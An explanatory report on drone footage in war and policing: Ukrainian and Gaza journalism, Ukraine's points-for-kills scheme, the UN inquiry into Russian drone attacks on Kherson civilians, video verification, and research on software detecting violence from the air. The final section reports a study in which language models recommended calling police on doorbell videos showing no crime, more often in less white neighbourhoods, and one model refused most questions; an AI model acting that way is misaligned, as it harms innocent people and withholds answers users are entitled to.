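Reporters, soldiers and investigators use drone footage of combat for different purposes. Reporters fly drones to show the public a battle or its aftermath, and they tend to keep the pictures that help them tell a story. Soldiers film because they steer and aim through the camera, and they mostly publish successful strikes. Investigators mostly collect footage shot by reporters and soldiers, and rely most on what they can tie to a place, a date and a victim.

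### A battle seen through soldiers' cameras

Frontline's *2000 Meters to Andriivka* (2025), a documentary by the Ukrainian journalist Mstyslav Chernov, follows soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. They advance towards a village near Bakhmut through a strip of forest just over a mile long, with minefields on both sides. Chernov and his colleague Alex Babenko walked the route with cameras, but the brigade had been fighting there for two months before they arrived, so they used its own recordings for the earlier battles.

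Chernov told Frontline (2025) that units film their operations to work out later what went wrong and how someone got hurt. In The Ukrainian Week's *I never wanted to be a war reporter*, Babenko says the soldiers shot almost all of the helmet-camera footage on their own, as personal recordings. In both accounts, the soldiers filmed for their own use rather than for a cinema audience.

One battle in the film combines footage from seven cameras, which Chernov lists in Documentary Magazine's *Metric of Loss*. Two were on the battlefield, two at headquarters and one at the hospital where the wounded arrived. The other two were on drones, one of them a suicide drone that explodes when it hits its target, so part of the film was shot by a weapon in use.

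The film's editor, Michelle Mizner, went through hundreds of hours of helmet footage. The team looked for battles near the places where Chernov had walked, and preferred those with a clear start and goal to those too chaotic to follow. This selection makes the fighting easier to understand than it probably was for the men in it. The film stays with the Ukrainian side, so viewers see Russian soldiers only as Ukrainians saw them.

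Chernov expected the helmet footage to bring viewers close to the soldiers, but it distanced them because viewers rarely see the face of the person wearing the camera. Test audiences or colleagues grew bored with long scenes, and short ones felt like a computer game. He and Mizner added the men's conversations about mending a toilet or giving up smoking, and used moments when a soldier turned the camera on himself. Drone footage distances viewers even more, since the people in it are often small figures seen from above.

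### News drones over Gaza

Since October 2023 Israel has kept foreign reporters out of Gaza, except on occasional trips under army control, so Palestinian journalists have supplied most of the pictures. The Intercept's *Israel Leveled Gaza — Then Killed the Drone Journalists* (2025) argues that only drones can begin to capture the scale of the destruction. Someone standing in a ruined street sees a few buildings, while a drone can show that the next twenty streets look the same. Mahmoud al-Basos took such a picture of Jabalia, in northern Gaza, on 19 January 2025, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu distributed it.

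An aerial picture shows how much was destroyed, but not who lived there, what the attacker was aiming at or whether fighters had used the buildings. Reporters have to find that out on the ground. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, used drone footage by the freelancer Mustafa Thuraya alongside its own crews' reporting. His last clips show journalists in blue vests inspecting a heap of concrete and wires while men pull out bodies and children watch.

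### Deaths, consent and positions

Anyone who publishes combat footage has to decide whether to show people dying. Chernov thinks a war film has failed if the audience leaves the cinema calling it beautiful. He wanted viewers to keep watching his film without enjoying it, and he gives this as one reason the editing took so long. Leaving deaths out is also a problem, because it makes the war look less brutal than it is.

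Chernov's team spent almost a year getting consent from the soldiers' families and the brigade. A family can speak for a dead soldier but can't be sure what he would have wanted. The brigade's consent raises a different problem, because it gives an army unit some say over what the public sees of its battles. Nobody asks the enemy soldiers in a drone video for consent, and one of their mothers may learn of her son's death from a clip set to music.

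Footage can also reveal a unit's position, because an enemy may be able to work it out from a tree line or a road junction in the background. Editors can delay publication, crop the picture or leave out wide shots, but each of these makes the footage harder for outsiders to check. The soldiers near Andriivka also tried to hide the journalists' arrival from any Russians listening to the radio by calling Chernov's team "pencils".

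On 28 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree telling Ukraine's government to stop the media from publishing the consequences of damage to critical infrastructure and the timetable for repairs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. This information could help Russia decide whether to strike a power station again. But Ukrainians without power would also like to know how long repairs will take and whether officials had protected the station properly.

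When an army supplies footage, it chooses the clip. Chernov's team could search through hours of recordings and walk over the same ground, but a newsroom that receives twenty seconds from a press office can do neither. The newsroom can still tell viewers who supplied the clip, ask for the minutes before and after it, and report if the army refuses.

### Points for filmed hits

Ukraine rewards drone units with equipment for hits they can prove on video. The scheme, which the government calls Army of Drones: Bonus or ePoints, began as a trial in 2024. A unit uploads its footage, receives points for each confirmed hit and spends them on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, jammers and ground robots to the armed forces.

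One video is seldom enough to confirm the result of a drone strike. When a pilot flies a first-person-view drone into a truck, the explosion destroys the camera and the picture turns to static, even if software guided the last few seconds. A second drone watching from above can show whether the truck burned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

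Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, gave an early list of point values in Defense Mirror's *Ukrainian Forces to Get Reward Points for Killing Russian Soldiers, Destroying Equipment*. Units earned 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. They could exchange 43 points for a heavy "Baba Yaga" drone, which a unit could earn by killing eight soldiers, or by destroying a tank and killing one soldier.

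The government can change the point values to influence which targets units pursue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that by August 2025, destroying a tank earned only 8 points, while killing a drone pilot earned 25.

The rewards are large. According to UNITED24 Media, the unit Magyar's Birds collected over 16,000 points, enough for about 500 daytime first-person-view drones, 500 night-time ones, 100 heavy Vampire drones and 40 reconnaissance drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026), 95 per cent of drone units have joined the system. Units used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias in the first months of 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) gives this as $319,000, evidently a slip for $319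 million.

The drones first carried cameras so that pilots could steer. Commanders could then use the recordings to check pilots' claims. Later, the government began to give out new drones as a reward, but only for filmed hits. A pilot choosing between two targets now has a reason to prefer the one that is easier to film or worth more points, even if the other is a greater danger to nearby soldiers.

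The incentive is most troubling when the pilot is unsure whether to strike. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a "panicked soldier" whom Ukraine's Spartan Brigade killed in April 2026. Panic alone did not give him legal protection. But panic, surrender and injury can look alike on a small screen, and a points scheme rewards the pilot's unit for deciding to strike. A government can weaken this pressure by giving more points for a captured soldier than for a dead one. None of these reports shows that a pilot killed someone unlawfully for points.

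Officials defend the scheme on practical grounds. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Equipment goes to the units that use it well, and they choose what they need. Units exchange their points for weapons, not for cash payments to pilots, and more drones may keep their own soldiers alive. In *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the BBC describes a military trying to gain every advantage it can against a much more powerful opponent.

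In *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, Fedorov also values the information the uploaded videos give about which targets units are hitting and where. This information is useful, but units have no reason to upload their misses. The videos alone can't show how many drones it took to destroy a tank, or how often a strike hit someone it should not have.

Andriy Poltoratskyi, a drone commander, says in the same article that pilots, units and even senior commanders compete, and he calls this healthy. He adds that when the Russians launch an offensive, the competition stops and everyone works together regardless of points. That may be true of his unit, but his remark also suggests that he sees a possible conflict between collecting points and protecting people.

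### Videos of attacks on civilians in Kherson

Investigators have used drone footage to establish crimes that the drone operators boasted about. Ukrainian-held Kherson, in southern Ukraine, lies across the Dnipro River from Russian troops. From July 2024, Russian drone pilots attacked people there as they walked, cycled, drove or waited for buses, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). Russian Telegram channels published hundreds of videos of the attacks, often with music and threats.

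The commission, a three-member panel set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, examined more than 300 of these videos and established where 124 of them were filmed. It identified and interviewed people in the videos, and collected death certificates and medical reports. One video showed a drone chasing a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle. The footage was good evidence of the attack, but the caption wrongly announced that "this individual has been eliminated". She had survived with a leg injury and described the attack to the commission.

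Several clues indicated who had filmed the attacks. The footage could only have come from the drones' video feeds, so the channels must have had access to the pilots' material. The on-screen displays often matched those of DJI, the Chinese company whose consumer drones both armies use. Residents saw or heard the drones arriving from the Russian side of the river. The channels also named Russian units, and the commission confirmed that these units were operating in the area.

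The commission also used the videos to establish intent. An artillery crew firing from 15 kilometres away may not know who is near the target, but a drone pilot watches the person until the explosive falls. Most of the attacks happened in daylight, and the commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its doors to open before dropping the explosive. A mistake could explain a single blurred clip, but it is very unlikely to explain months of similar attacks, recorded and published by people close to the units.

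The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians. It also found that publishing videos of civilians being killed and injured was itself a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. That finding concerns the Russian channels, but it should make newsrooms think about how much of such a clip they need to show to report it.

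By October 2025 the commission had examined over 500 videos for a wider investigation and geolocated 247 of them. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) describes attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river and says the commission had identified individual pilots as well as units. The commission added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands from their homes. *Deadly drones* (2025), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), also drew on geolocated videos and called for an end to deliberate attacks on civilians. According to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), in *UN*, the commission's chair said in a later update, with casualty figures up to September 2026, that Russian media and forums were still publishing such material.

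The videos cannot show how common the attacks were, because the channels chose which footage to publish. The commission took its casualty figures from local officials, who counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured in three regions since July 2024. It also investigated Russian accusations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians on the left bank. Russia did not answer its questions or let it in, and the former residents it interviewed had not seen such attacks. The commission reached no conclusion about whether the accusations were true.

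### How investigators check a video

The Berkeley Protocol sets out how to turn online material into evidence that a court might accept. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, first issued the guide in 2020. For a drone video from a Telegram channel, for example, the investigator first records how they searched for it and makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant and safe to collect. They then save the file with its web address, its caption and the time of collection.

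Next they preserve it. Software calculates a hash, a string of characters that acts as the file's fingerprint. If someone later changes even a single frame, the hash no longer matches. Like the seals on the gas samples from Ukraine, a hash does not show that the evidence was genuine to begin with.

Investigators verify drone footage by examining its source, file and content. They check who posted the video first and what else that account has published. The file may contain metadata, such as the recording time and camera model, though messaging apps often remove it. Investigators also compare roofs, roads and trees in the video with satellite images to find where it was filmed, and look for older copies that would show that the clip is recycled.

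Shadows can help investigators work out what time a video was filmed. If a 10-metre lamp post casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On a known date at a known place, this happens at most twice, once before midday and once after, and the direction of the shadow shows which. In the last step, analysis, the investigator combines the video with witness statements, medical records and other evidence, as the commission did in Kherson.

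### The killing of Hamza al-Dahdouh and Mustafa Thuraya

On 7 January 2024 an Israeli missile struck a car near Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. It killed Thuraya, the Al Jazeera journalist Hamza al-Dahdouh and their driver, Qusay Salem, and badly wounded two freelance reporters. The men were returning from a house that Israel had bombed, where Thuraya had flown his drone.

The Israeli army said it had struck "a terrorist who operated an aircraft that posed a threat to IDF troops". Its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, then told NBC that the drone had made the men look like terrorists. On 10 January the army said the drone had posed an "immediate" threat. It also said that Thuraya belonged to Hamas and that al-Dahdouh belonged to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

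The Washington Post obtained Thuraya's drone footage from a production company in Turkey, which had received the memory card from the scene. Loveluck, Piper and colleagues, in *Drone footage raises questions about Israeli justification for deadly strike*, found 38 clips, lasting just over 11 minutes. The drone was in the air by 10:39 and stopped recording at 10:55. Thuraya briefly zoomed out twice, showing about a mile of land in two directions. No Israeli soldiers or equipment appear in any clip. A second strike hit the site at about 11:01, and the missile hit the car at about 11:10, 15 minutes after the last clip.

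Two analysts examined satellite images from that day and found no sign of military forces within about 1.2 miles of the launch point. A company's vehicle-detection software found no armoured vehicles in a wider area. The evidence is limited because a drone can send live video without recording it, satellites photograph a place only at certain moments, and a few soldiers in a building would not show up. But when the newspaper gave the army the footage and asked it to point out any moment at which the drone had threatened its troops, the army replied that it had nothing to add.

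The claim about membership is based on documents, one of which the army published. It is dated June 2022 and lists al-Dahdouh's name beside a payment of $224. A former Israeli intelligence official thought it authentic, while a historian of Islamic Jihad found its wording and its mix of English and Arabic unusual. The army did not release the document about Thuraya, who had once worked as a photographer for a ministry in Gaza's Hamas-led government. Al-Dahdouh's father and an official told the newspaper that al-Dahdouh had recently received permission to leave Gaza, which Israel would be unlikely to give a known militant. Even if genuine, the documents would not show that the drone threatened anyone.

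The Washington Post found no other case in which Israel had targeted journalists for flying drones. But a year later, Bellingcat's *Shot From Above* (2025), part of a joint investigation by several news organisations, identified several drone journalists in Gaza who were killed or injured shortly after filming from the air. An Israeli strike killed al-Basos on 15 March 2025, two months after he photographed Jabalia. Israel killed three more journalists in a car after the October 2025 ceasefire and said they had been operating a hostile drone, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Israel kills three journalists in Gaza*, which relays a Washington Post report.

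### Journalists killed by drones in Ukraine

In October 2025, Russian first-person-view drones killed three journalists in eastern Ukraine. The French photographer Antoni Lallican died on 3 October, and Alyona Hramova and Yevhen Karmazin of the Ukrainian channel Freedom died in Kramatorsk on 23 October. Radio Svoboda reported that the International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, also counted 12 journalists injured by Russian forces that year and at least 18 who came under fire but were not hurt.

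The institute says that Russian forces increasingly use "PRESS" markings to find and attack journalists. Chernov had reached a similar view in 2023. He explains in his film that he left his blue vest behind because it would have made his team "priority targets". Three deaths are too few to show how often pilots recognise the markings, but a live camera at least gives a pilot the chance to read them. Russia accuses Ukraine of using drones to kill reporters working for Russian media.

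On 18 November 2026, a Russian attack with Shahed drones killed Khrystyna Lysenko, a producer at a local television channel in Odesa, as she walked to work. A Shahed is a long-range attack drone that usually flies to coordinates set before launch, so there may have been no pilot to see her, and a press vest would have made no difference. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ukraine : la productrice Khrystyna Lysenko meurt dans un bombardement russe* (2026) cites a Reporters Without Borders count that lists her as the 17th media worker killed since February 2022. Ukraine's Institute of Mass Information had already counted 106 by June 2025, probably because it also includes media workers who died as soldiers or away from their jobs.

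### Why a reporter's drone looks like a military one

Thuraya flew a DJI Mavic 2, a shop-bought drone about the size of a shoe box. Russian forces have adapted its successor, the Mavic 3, to drop explosives in Ukraine, and both armies there use DJI models for scouting. Soldiers can identify a reporter by a vest, but they cannot read any marking on a small drone in the air, and its pilot may be hundreds of metres away.

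Reporters' drone flights also resemble scouting. After an air strike, a reporter hovers a drone over the ruins, turns the camera slowly and pulls back to show the neighbourhood. A soldier checking the damage or looking for another target would do much the same. The person holding the controller also looks like a military drone pilot, and both sides in Ukraine hunt drone pilots.

Losing control of a drone can make the confusion worse. In November 2023, the Gaza journalist Motaz Azaiza accused the Israeli army of taking over his drone and moving it behind Israeli lines, and other operators told Forbidden Stories they had lost control of theirs. The army did not respond to questions about this. Soldiers who saw such a drone overhead would have good reason to think someone was spying on them.

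Watching for longer does not always prevent mistakes. On 25 August 2025 Israeli forces attacked Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, killing 22 people, five of them journalists. The army said after an initial inquiry that its soldiers had aimed at a Hamas camera on the roof. *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025), a Reuters analysis carried in L'Orient Today, contradicts this account and says that the army planned the attack using drone footage. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025), a tank fired at a Reuters cameraman and the agency's live camera, which had filmed openly from that spot every day for several weeks. If the army did believe that the camera belonged to Hamas, it made that mistake despite having its own drone footage.

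Software would have the same trouble. A program can learn to recognise a Mavic by its shape or radio signal, but a reporter's Mavic and a soldier's may be identical in both. Suppose 1,000 small drones fly over part of a front and ten belong to reporters. A program that labelled every drone hostile would be 99 per cent accurate but would misidentify all ten reporters' drones.

Reporters could tell an army about their flights in advance, but that would reveal their location to people who might harm them. Journalists in Gaza told the Washington Post that the army had issued no official rules on drones, though an officer had privately warned one of them not to fly. A soldier who is unsure can follow the pilot for a few minutes and look for a press vest, a camera crew or an ambulance. A machine would do this only if someone had programmed it to hold fire when in doubt.

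## Tests of whether machines can recognise violence in a crowd

Researchers have spent more than a decade building programs that label people or scenes in drone video as violent or not violent. From the air, a man throwing a stone looks much like a man throwing a flower, so software can mistake one for the other. In a 2018 laboratory test, one program labelled about nine in ten people correctly. But actors had staged the violence a few metres from the camera, and about half of the people in the pictures were violent. At most demonstrations nearly everyone is peaceful, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

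### How an early detector worked

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) described a drone system that labelled people in three steps. The software is now old, but it shows clearly what a detector measures and where errors occur.

The software first looked for people, using a neural network that scanned each picture at several scales to find both large, near figures and small, distant ones. It found 10,558 of the 10,863 people in the researchers' drone pictures, or 97.2 per cent. The other 305 never reached the later steps, so the software could not flag them whatever they were doing.

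A second network then placed 14 points on each body: the head, the neck, and both shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. It placed 87.6 per cent of the points correctly, meaning within five pixels of where a person had marked them. It found almost all the hips and about 95 per cent of the shoulders, but only about 60 per cent of the wrists. This weakness matters because people punch, stab and throw with their hands.

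Finally, the software joined the points into a stick figure and calculated the angles between the limbs. The angle θ at an elbow, for example, follows from two arrows, u from the elbow to the shoulder and v from the elbow to the wrist:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If the upper arm is level and the forearm points straight up, θ is 90 degrees. If the network puts the wrist five pixels too far to one side, the angle changes by about 7 degrees when the forearm is 40 pixels long in the picture. When the drone is higher and the forearm is only 10 pixels long, the same error changes the angle by about 27 degrees, which could make one pose look like another.

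A classifier trained on labelled examples then sorted each set of angles into one of six groups: punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting, strangling or neutral. There was no group for throwing, so the software would have had to label a stone-thrower as neutral or as committing one of the five violent acts.

Twenty-five people aged 18 to 25 acted out the five violent acts while a small drone photographed them from heights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. The 2,000 pictures each show two to ten people, and 5,124 of the figures in them, or 47 per cent, are acting out violence.

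The software labelled 88.8 per cent of the test figures correctly, compared with 77.8 per cent for an earlier system on the same collection. It did best on kicking (94 per cent) and worst on shooting (82 per cent). Its accuracy fell as more people in the picture were violent:

| Violent people in the picture | Labels correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 90.6% |
| 3 | 88.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% |

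Singh and colleagues suggested that when a picture showed more people, the software missed some of them or misplaced their limbs. Both problems would probably be worse in a dense crowd.

The test was easier than real use in other ways. The researchers split the figures at random into training and test sets, so the same 25 actors almost certainly appeared in both. They filmed from 8 metres at most, much lower than a drone that drops gas from 20 or 30 metres. The software also judged single pictures, in which a raised fist can be the start of a punch or a greeting. It processed only about five pictures a second with ten people in view, even with the heavy computing done on remote servers. Modern hardware would be faster.

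### Training on simulated crowds

Detectors learn from examples, and there is little video of violent crowds filmed from the air. Filming real violence can also endanger the camera operator. *UAV-CROWD* (Rahmun, Deb and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a simulator built with software used to make many video games. It could show a virtual drone's view of 150 computer-controlled characters at once in randomly generated streets.

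The researchers used it to make 240 clips from about 3.5 metres above the ground. In half, the characters punched, kicked, shot at or chased one another, and in the other half they talked, walked, dispersed or danced. The researchers then trained two standard networks to label whole clips as violent or non-violent, a simpler task than picking out individuals. They trained each network on three collections of real video, first alone and then with the simulated clips added.

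Adding the simulated clips raised accuracy on real video in every case, by between 2.1 and 8.2 percentage points. On a collection of real crowd scenes, one network's accuracy rose from 88 to 94 per cent. These gains are uncertain because each set of real test clips contained only 40 to 50 videos, and the smallest gain amounts to one more correct clip out of 48.

Networks trained only on simulated clips scored 98 and 100 per cent on other simulated clips, but only 48 to 57 per cent on real ones, about as good as guessing. They had evidently learned features of the simulation that real footage lacks, such as a smooth camera and a small set of animated movements. A developer who tested a detector only in simulation could therefore believe it was nearly perfect even if it could not recognise real violence.

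Rahmun and colleagues saw little benefit in adding more real video instead of simulated video, but the largest gain in their results, 12.2 points, came from adding fight scenes from films to the real crowd videos. Some of the improvement from simulation may therefore have come from having more examples. Most of the real clips were not filmed from the air, so the experiment did not measure how well the networks would recognise violence in drone footage.

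### Drone footage in 2025 and 2026

Violence detectors for ground-level video have long scored well on standard tests. A table in *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences* lists scores of about 94 to 96 per cent for one earlier system on clips of ice-hockey fights and films.

These results do not carry over well to drones. In *A2Seek*, Mo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that methods designed for fixed cameras near the ground lost a lot of accuracy on drone footage. They assembled a large collection of unusual events filmed from the air and trained a model on it, which they report improved average precision, a standard score for detectors, by up to 22 per cent. "Unusual events" is a broader category than violence, so the gain does not measure how well the model detects fights.

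Height and viewing angle explain much of the difficulty. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 67 earlier works on aerial and satellite images. It compared the same methods under easier and harder conditions, such as a lower and a higher camera, and accuracy fell in 315 of 318 cases. In one set of tests, detectors at high altitude achieved only 27 per cent of their low-altitude score, and detectors looking straight down achieved 37 per cent of their score from the side. Among the exceptions was one collection in which the pictures taken from highest up were the easiest, though they also differed in viewing angle and content. None of this work was about violence, but a detector has to find people and their arms before it can tell what they are doing.

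Much recent research uses vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A police officer could in principle ask such a model who started a fight, instead of relying on a fixed list of poses. *Can Vision-Language Models Think from the Sky?* (2026) calls general-purpose models "brittle" in high-altitude scenes, where objects are tiny and crowded together. Further training on drone scenes raised one model's score on questions about a single picture from 0.39 to 0.71 out of 1. In *Drone-PUR* (2026), Wu, Cao and colleagues also describe small targets and changing viewpoints as difficulties, and they provide 175,000 training examples to help models handle them.

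Training models on aerial pictures seems to help much more than making them larger. Angelidis and colleagues found that a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) typically scored 3.4 percentage points higher on aerial tests. People scored at least 19 points higher than the models. Training on aerial pictures raised one model's overall score on such a test from 47 to 74 per cent.

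### Who attacked whom?

Before using force on someone in a fight, police need to know which person is the attacker. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the attacker in 2,683 short clips from social media and existing collections of violent and security-camera footage. Seventeen models and model variants were given 15,004 multiple-choice questions about who attacked whom and how. The best answered 47 per cent correctly, while 34 people got 83.5 per cent right on a sample of 170 questions.

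The models did worse as the questions became more specific. They averaged 44 per cent on questions about a single fact, such as the type of attack, and 27 per cent when they had to match the attacker, the act and the victim. The questions had four to eight possible answers, so guessing would score between 12.5 and 25 per cent.

The models' errors also tended to be false accusations. When asked what role a person played, they labelled 37 per cent of victims and 32 per cent of bystanders as aggressors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the models treated being close to the violence, or being easy to see, as a sign of guilt. In a separate test, the researchers asked four of the stronger models whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. Most of them judged 78 to 90 per cent of aggressive clips correctly, but only around 60 per cent or less of harmless ones, where guessing would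 score 50 per cent.

Five of the six models the researchers tried did better when told to work out the direction of the attack and each person's role before answering, and the best score rose to 51 per cent. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT 5.1, did slightly worse. It was the only closed commercial model in the study, and OpenAI had released newer ones by the time the results appeared, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. But the clips were not drone footage, and the researchers left out details they could not agree on, while a drone over a crowd would film many such ambiguous scenes.

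None of these studies measures how often current software correctly picks out violent individuals in a real crowd filmed from a drone. Scores above 90 per cent come from staged fights, films and selected clips, so they do not measure the accuracy of a police system.

### The French trial around the Paris Olympics

France has tested camera-analysis software outside the laboratory. A May 2023 law allowed the police, transport companies and some towns to try it at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until March 2025. The law covered images from both drones and surveillance cameras, but the published results come from surveillance cameras. The software could only alert a person watching the screens, who then decided what to do.

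The French trial tested software for detecting eight kinds of event, none of which was fighting. *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), by the French human rights organisation LDH, quotes the government's list: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires. Most of these are easier to define than violence, so the trial probably shows what software can do under fairly favourable conditions.

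The official assessment, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that performance varied widely by type of event. The percentages below are calculated from its counts and show precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

| Event | Correct alarms | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive density | Paris police 359 of 401 (90%); Paris transport company RATP 305 of 346 (88%); national railway SNCF 5 of 5 | Difficulty counting tightly packed people |
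| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP 1,222 of 1,546 (79%); SNCF 660 of 893 (74%) | Shadows, branches, animals, and people standing just outside the area |
| Wrong direction | Paris police 21 of 21 | Software set the wrong way round at the Cannes marathon |
| Crowd movement | Paris police 2 of 2 | Too few cases to judge; groups calmly walking the same way |
| Abandoned objects | RATP 42 of 193 (22%); SNCF 206 of 629 (33%) | Benches, bins, puddles, and homeless people sitting still |
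| Fire | Paris police 4 of 7 | Vehicle lights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunset |
| Weapons | No full count; tested only in Cannes | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs, and a man scratching his nose |
| Person on the ground | No full count | Objects of a similar size and, in Cannes, the pavement |

The software was best at mostly geometric tasks, such as detecting whether a person had crossed a line or counting the people in an area. It did worst when it had to interpret the scene, as with abandoned luggage, because a suitcase looks the same whether its owner has left it behind or is standing just outside the picture. In early tests, it raised so many false alarms for fallen people that the Paris police did not use this function during the Games.

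Even correct alarms were often useless. During the Olympics, the SNCF received 270 alarms about abandoned objects. Of these, 102 were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, and the company considered only the other 21 relevant. At the 2024 Cannes film festival, different software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer to go and look.

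Results in Cannes improved later that year, after the town chose lower cameras and the supplier adjusted the settings. At the Christmas market, the software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed in the earlier test. Police checked one other weapon alarm there and found a blunt sword someone had won at a fairground stall.

The trial provides little evidence of how much the software missed. To measure this, people would have had to watch the same video in full and note every event, which the operators rarely did. Some operators had also set high thresholds to limit the number of alarms. The software could therefore have missed many dense crowds despite its 90 per cent precision in detecting them.

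The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software was of limited but real practical use. It noted that there were so many police at the Games that they would probably have noticed most incidents without it. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, called the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, in a summary of Dumont and de La Gontrie's *Rapport d'information* (2025). It saw several reasons to extend the trial, and a later Assemblée nationale paper discusses running a trial at the 2030 Winter Games.

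### Why most alarms in a peaceful crowd would be false

The French software raised many alarms partly because the events it was meant to detect are common in a station. Violence at a demonstration is usually rare, so precision is much harder to achieve.

Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 5,000 are violent. A detector catches 90 per cent of them, which gives 18 true alarms. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 4,980 peaceful people, which gives 249 false ones.

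precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 18 / (18 + 249) ≈ 7%

About 93 of every 100 people it flagged would be peaceful. Yet its accuracy would be 95 per cent, a figure that a manufacturer could honestly advertise. Reducing the share of peaceful people wrongly flagged makes a large difference:

| Peaceful people wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
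| 5% | 18 | 249 | 7% |
| 1% | 18 | About 50 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 18 | About 5 | 78% |

This problem is hard to see in standard tests because they contain so much violence. *Detection, Retrieval, and Explanation Unified* (2025) uses a well-known test set of 500 violent and 300 non-violent videos. On that set, a detector with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise 450 true alarms and 15 false ones, a precision of 97 per cent. The precision is this high only because violent cases make up a much larger share of the total. Singh and colleagues did not report how many neutral people their software flagged, so nobody can work out from their accuracy figure how well it would work over a real march.

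Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring the software to flag a person twice in a row, but the errors are not independent, so a second check is likely to repeat the first mistake. A woman holding up a banner, for example, has her arm raised in the next picture too. If the errors were independent, the 5 per cent false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25 per cent and the number of false alarms to about 12. The detector would catch about 16 violent people instead of 18, and precision would rise to 57 per cent.

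Police could also point the drone at a place where trouble has already started. In a group of 50 with 10 violent people, the original detector would correctly flag nine of the violent people and wrongly flag two peaceful ones, a precision of 82 per cent. This is a much better use of such software, but the software adds less because someone has to find the trouble first.

A false alarm does little harm if it only makes an officer look at a screen and the officer notices the mistake. If the alarm released gas, the same detector would target 249 peaceful people and 18 violent ones, and the gas would also reach anyone standing beside them.

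### A violent act is not always a reason for force

A detector without any of these errors might correctly report that one man is pushing another to the ground. The first man may be attacking the second, defending himself, playing with a friend, or making an arrest as a plain-clothes officer. The movement can be the same in all these cases. They differ in what happened beforehand, who the people are and what they intend, and the picture may show none of that.

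Thrown objects raise the same difficulty. From 30 metres up, a stone and a flower may each cover only a few pixels. A better camera could make them distinguishable but would not show whether a man throwing a bottle was aiming at an officer or passing it to a friend.

In Cannes, for example, the software correctly detected the soldiers' rifles, but the soldiers were there to protect the market. *CueBench*, a test of how software understands unusual events, was designed around such cases. For example, climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear and alarming without it. According to the paper's abstract, current models have a superficial grasp of this kind of context.

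A correct label also does not show whether force is necessary. A man who has thrown one stone and is walking home has committed a violent act, but gassing him would not prevent any violence. Training a detector on more pictures of stone-throwing would make it better at identifying him, but would not help police decide what to do about him.

### Should the police be called?

Language models can at least answer a question about what to do. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) put such a question to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, using 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had posted online. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators judged that 39 per cent showed a theft or break-in. In the rest, people were mostly waiting at a door,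 leaving or talking to a resident.

The researchers gave each model up to ten still pictures from a video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times per video to allow for random variation.

The models rarely reported a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did so in 0.5 per cent of its answers and Claude in 12 per cent. But they recommended calling the police much more often, even in videos where the annotators had seen no crime:

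| Model | Said to call the police when there was no crime |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% |

In one case GPT-4 described a person as "simply standing near the door", with no sign of a crime. When asked about calling the police, it described the same person as "suspiciously lingering" and recommended a call. GPT-4's low figure should also be read with caution, because the model refused to answer the police question about 80 per cent of the time and the researchers excluded those refusals.

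All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police when the video was filmed at night. After allowing for what happened in the video and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to do so in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the researchers had not told them where the videos came from. The skin tone of the person in the video did not have the effect the researchers had expected. Claude and GPT-4 gave different types of answer for 77 per cent of the videos they both answered.

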